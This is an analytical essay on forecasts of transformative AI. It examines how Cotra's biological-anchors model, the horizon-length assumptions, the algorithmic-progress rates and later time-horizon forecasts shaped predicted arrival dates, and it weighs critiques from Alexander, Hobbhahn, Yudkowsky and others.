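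The next two were her doubt that such a model would have to learn new skills efficiently, and the language-model anchor she added. Cutting the horizon from 32 seconds to one reduces the training compute required by 1.5 orders of magnitude, equivalent to almost four years at 2.5-fold annual growth, but only for the probability moved to the new anchor.

Cotra's other reasons had little to do with horizons. Profitable AI products could attract more research money, deep learning had kept improving with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, partly because large companies rent chips for much less than she had assumed. Correcting the error makes the dates about two and a half years earlier.

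A change in the opposite direction was almost as large. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra had scaled data with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 data points, nine times as many as in the earlier point calculation, which delays the forecast by about 2.4 years.

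These two corrections nearly cancel, so much of the ten-year shift probably came from the lower bar and the shorter horizons it allowed, though their effects overlap too much to separate. The lower bar also depends on an assumption that readers of the update questioned. If AI researchers mostly wait for computers to finish experiments, ten times as much research labour won't produce progress ten times as fast.

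### Running the model with other weights

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher at Apollo Research, adapted Cotra's model in 2022. He thought the evolution anchor was implausible because gradient descent is much more efficient than natural selection. He also doubted the genome anchor because he saw no good reason to equate bytes of DNA with a network's parameters. He cut their combined weight from 20% to 4% and spread the difference over the other anchors.

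| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Model's compute relative to the brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times |
| Time for algorithms to become twice as efficient | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Median year | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

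Hobbhahn's best guess is 16 years earlier than Cotra's median, although he gave long horizons slightly more weight than she did. Model size accounts for a lot of the difference. In Cotra's formula, a smaller model needs less compute per data point and fewer data points, so she estimates that a tenfold change in the model's compute changes the training total by about a hundredfold. Hobbhahn's model is about 30 times smaller than hers, which cuts the total about 500-fold and brings the date forward almost seven years at 2.5-fold annual growth. He also assumed that algorithms improve much faster.

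The aggressive case tests the horizon assumption better because it moves most of the probability for the three horizon anchors into the short range. Its median is only four years earlier than Hobbhahn's best guess, even though it also assumes a smaller model and faster algorithms. Hobbhahn did not change the horizon ranges themselves. He wasn't sure the concept captured what mattered, but he had no better replacement.

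Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model (2023) built on Cotra's forecast by letting AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Its central setting requires 10^36 FLOP of effective compute for AI that can automate the whole economy. That is about 30 times the medium-horizon median and a hundredth of the long-horizon median, so anyone who revises their view of the horizon has to change this total.

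A longer horizon would delay transformative AI, but its effects could then spread faster because more AI labour would be available once training ends. This is because a longer horizon increases the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run it. Suppose a model with 1.9 × 10^13 parameters needs 20 data points per parameter and has a horizon of three forward passes. Training it takes about 10^29 FLOP. If training lasts four months, the same chips could afterwards run about 350 million copies, each making one forward pass a second. With a horizon a hundred times as long, the developer would need a hundred times as many chips to finish training in four months, and could then run 35 billion copies.

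### Whether algorithmic progress explains the miss

By 2026, most forecasters thought Cotra's median of 2050 was too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander mainly blames her low estimate of algorithmic progress. He thinks the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave the result close to the medium-horizon anchor.

His claim about algorithms is well supported, at least up to 2025. By Cotra's trends, the $1 billion she expected a developer to spend that year would have bought about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. She expected twice the actual spending but less than half the actual chip performance per dollar, so these errors nearly cancelled. But algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, rather than the 1.3-fold a year she expected, so she underestimated their progress by a factor of 65.

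Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Even the image-recognition study's 16-month halving time, which she had judged too fast for other tasks, gives only a 1.7-fold gain each year. Alexander attributes this to the study measuring progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Nostalgebraist, a blogger and early critic of the forecast, had pointed out how little research lay behind this number.

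Hadshar provides separate evidence that the growth rates matter. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), about chip prices, spending on AI and algorithmic efficiency. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model without changing her anchors. The model then gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, a forecast decades later than Cotra's own. Some of these answers soon proved too pessimistic, but they show how far the date can move while the horizon weights stay fixed.

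However, one of Alexander's growth figures needs correcting. He takes them from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, but *Takeoff speeds update* gives about 12-fold growth a year, against the roughly 2.5-fold that Davidson's model originally assumed. Alexander's 10.7 is close enough to 12, but his 3.6 seems to be a slip, since he also gives it as the actual growth in physical compute, which he multiplies by three for algorithms to reach 10.7. The 2.5 also matches Cotra's own trends. Using 3.6 instead shrinks the gap between the short and long medians from 17.6 years to 12.6, which makes the horizon look less important than it was in her model.

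Alexander puts the gap AI has to close at about twelve orders of magnitude of compute. From GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon median, the gap is 11.5 orders of magnitude, which takes 29 years to close at 2.5-fold annual growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, transformative AI would arrive in 2049 or 2031. (The 2049 date is so close to Cotra's median partly by luck, because her model has faster growth before 2025 and ceilings later.) Correcting the growth rate therefore moves the date by 18 years, as does going from short horizons to long ones at Cotra's rate.

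So the horizon could have mattered as much as the growth rate, but it didn't move her median because of how she distributed the weights. She put 35% of the probability on anchors that require less compute than the medium anchor, 30% on the medium anchor, and 35% on anchors that require more compute or on "none of these". The halfway point therefore falls in the middle of the medium anchor's 30%. If a forecaster had put 50% on short horizons and taken the difference from the medium anchor, the halfway point would have fallen in the short range.

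The anchors also offset each other only at the median. Cotra's 10% chance by 2031 depended heavily on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, because the compute for a medium-horizon model would still be far out of reach by then. The weight on short horizons was therefore one of the most important numbers in the report for anyone deciding in 2020 how seriously to take the possibility of transformative AI within ten or fifteen years. Alexander complains that the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. He quotes Hobbhahn's explanation that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for things like algorithmic progress.

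Crox's report card offers another test, because he changed the growth rate and the compute requirement separately.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

In *Takeoff speeds update*, the model gives 2030 only after Crox both puts in Epoch AI's growth figures and lowers the compute requirement. (His overall estimate of 2030 averages over several scenarios.) Alexander attributes the date to the growth figures, but the lower requirement has the larger effect. Crox reduced it from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, about as much as moving from medium horizons to short ones, and this alone brought the date forward by eight years.

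Crox derived the lower figure from assumptions about task automation, not from horizons. He assumed that the AI systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in compute. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. His result still contradicts the idea that changing the compute requirement by a few orders of magnitude barely changes the forecast dates.

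Faster growth makes the horizon less important from here on. If compute starts from Grok 4's 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms and grows 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach the short-horizon median in 2027, the medium one in 2030 and the long one in 2034. But Crox doubts that spending can keep growing at its recent 2.5-fold a year much past 2030. At that rate, a training run in 2034 would cost about $1.4 trillion. The gap between the medium and long dates is therefore the most likely to lengthen.

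### The forecast as a bound, and the objection to anchors

Karnofsky used the forecast's expensive anchors to estimate roughly when even a wasteful method of building transformative AI would become affordable, not to pick the year it would arrive. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build it by brute trial and error on long tasks. On Cotra's projections, developers could pay for enormous training runs by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to find a better method. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

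This use of the forecast doesn't require knowing the true horizon, since a shorter one only makes the date earlier. But the date isn't a strict upper bound. Karnofsky accepted that developers might have the compute and still lack suitable data or training environments, which is one reason his probabilities for 2060 and 2100 aren't higher.

The horizon matters more to Karnofsky's figure for 2036. He found it hard to see how anyone could put the probability above 50%, partly because there would hardly be enough compute by then if long-horizon training proved necessary. A reader replied that too many things would have to go wrong for developers at once for AI to stay harmless until 2036. All the dangerous tasks would have to be long-horizon ones, skills learned on short tasks would have to fail to carry over, and developers would have to find no way to split up the long tasks or to learn from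 less data. Karnofsky answered that someone could have listed just as many possible routes to transformative AI in 1970 or 1990. The reader thought the difference was that several of these routes now looked within reach, with models approaching the size of a brain. The 2034 date for even the long-horizon median suggests that recent growth in compute supports the reader's view, provided that spending holds up.

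Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, rejected the anchors altogether in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Human engineers, unlike evolution, can have insights, so he saw little reason for AI to need anything like the computation that brains or evolution used. On this view, neither the number of synapses nor the length of an animal generation is much use for forecasting what training will require. Astral Codex Ten paraphrased him as saying that when AI is two years away, someone will still be publishing a biological estimate that puts it 30 years away. Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would probably find a new approach before the current one succeeded.

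Against the charge that such estimates always stay 30 years away, Cotra argues in her report that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, objects that most of the criticism targets assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how developers will build transformative AI. This fits his reading of the forecast as a bound, since a bound can still hold if a new approach makes AI cheaper.

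Alexander concludes in his retrospective that Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but that progress up to 2026 came mostly from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed, and not from a new approach. Her estimate of the growth in compute up to 2025 was also good. This doesn't show that her anchors were right, because developers have not yet built a transformative model and nobody knows how much compute one takes.

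### From training horizons to required time horizons

Later forecasters mostly estimated how long a task the finished model must be able to do, instead of how long its training tasks must be. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the first version, the forecaster chose the METR time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the forecasting model calculated when AI would reach it.

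Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, cut his time horizon requirement from three years to one in April 2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that moves the date a little over six months earlier, roughly a third of the change. The update also used METR's newer set of tasks and results from newer models.

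The required time horizon was nearly as hard to estimate as Cotra's effective horizon length. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project considered it unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Its forecasters also disagreed about how sharply the growth in time horizons would accelerate, which could change the forecast date a great deal.

They now give most weight to a different measure, how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a factor of 2 today and 20 for the Automated Coder. He assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the Automated Coder needed a factor of 40, the date would be only about five months later. The weak point is the estimate for today, which rests largely on surveys and personal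 judgement. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that forecasts based on time horizons, speed-ups and company revenue gave him almost the same date.

Cotra, who now works at METR, found in 2026 that she had again underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. The next month METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. Other forecasters had told her that her 10% chance of fully automated AI research by then seemed high, but she went back to thinking it was about right.

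She now doubts that many tasks are truly a year long. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month of programming is easier to divide, and companies nearly always split projects that take years of work into smaller pieces. If every long project could be split this way, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. A mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be an exception.

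Cotra's colleague Tom has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to do it, because this may grow much more slowly than the time one person needs. If so, models' time horizons, measured by one person's time, would start to accelerate. Cotra doesn't expect dividing the work to succeed completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months.
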